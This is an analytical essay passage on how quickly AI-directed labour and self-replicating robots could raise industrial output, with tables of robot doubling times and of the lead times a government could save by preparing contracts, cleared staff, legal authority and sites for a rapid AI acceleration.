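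Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones' cameras and giving advice. They estimate that better workers could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers who switched to manual jobs could double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace human workers and can collectively build more of themselves. In the third, very small machines do the building, and the amount of physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks.

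The tenfold figure seems optimistic for an emergency. Output per worker in the wartime aircraft industry rose about 2.8-fold in four years, even with new factories and enormous orders. Better instructions also would not end shortages of machine tools, copper or transformers, so actual output may rise much less than the workers' potential output.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. In one of their calculations, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, because it works day and night and is more productive than an average person. It would therefore pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and doubling the robots so quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labor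 in design and management lowers it again to about one year.

They expect the growth rate itself to double after one to five doublings in the number of robots, as robots become cheaper to make. With a value of three and no shortage of materials, the number of robots would grow as follows:

| Time since robots could first build more robots | Doublings | Growth in the number of robots |
|---|---|---|
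| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 5 years | 8 | 256-fold |

The last row has three doublings of a year each, three of six months and two of three months. Robots would therefore do little to shorten factory lead times during a 6- or 18-month acceleration, even if they could build one another from the first day. In a five-year acceleration they could shorten them a lot, and today's construction times would be a poor guide to the later years.

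Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They find that converting an American car plant could take 6 to 10 months, much less time than building a new factory. The first robot factories in an emergency might therefore be converted car plants, as some tank and aircraft suppliers' factories were in 1942.

### What a government could prepare

Some preparation is cheap because it involves only paperwork and practice. The table gives rough estimates of how much time it could save. The shorter time in the last row is based on Colossus 1 and the first phase of the Abilene data center.

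| Preparation | Lead time if begun at the warning | Lead time if prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Standing contracts for compute and research | 3–8 weeks | Days |
| Cleared researchers who have agreed to serve, with secure computers ready | 4–14 months | 2–6 weeks |
| Legal authority with rules already in force | Up to 18 months or more | Days, unless a court intervenes |
| Sites with permits, power and transformers | About 24 months | 4–13 months |

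Staff with security clearances and secure computers would make the biggest difference in a six-month acceleration. With them, a government laboratory that would otherwise open too late could start with more than four months left. Standing contracts save less time but matter more if officials are slow to recognize the warning. Prepared sites would help mainly in the 18-month case, and they are much more expensive because they keep power and equipment idle that a company would otherwise use straight away.

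These preparations would need regular updating. Researchers change jobs, new models need different software, and the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. A contract the government can renew each year meets that test better than a single large purchase of chips, which would soon be out of date.

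A government could also get its warning earlier if evaluators worked inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. They might notice an acceleration months before an outside report appeared. Companies could agree to admit them, or at least to report internal measurements regularly, without waiting for the draft's 18 months to pass.
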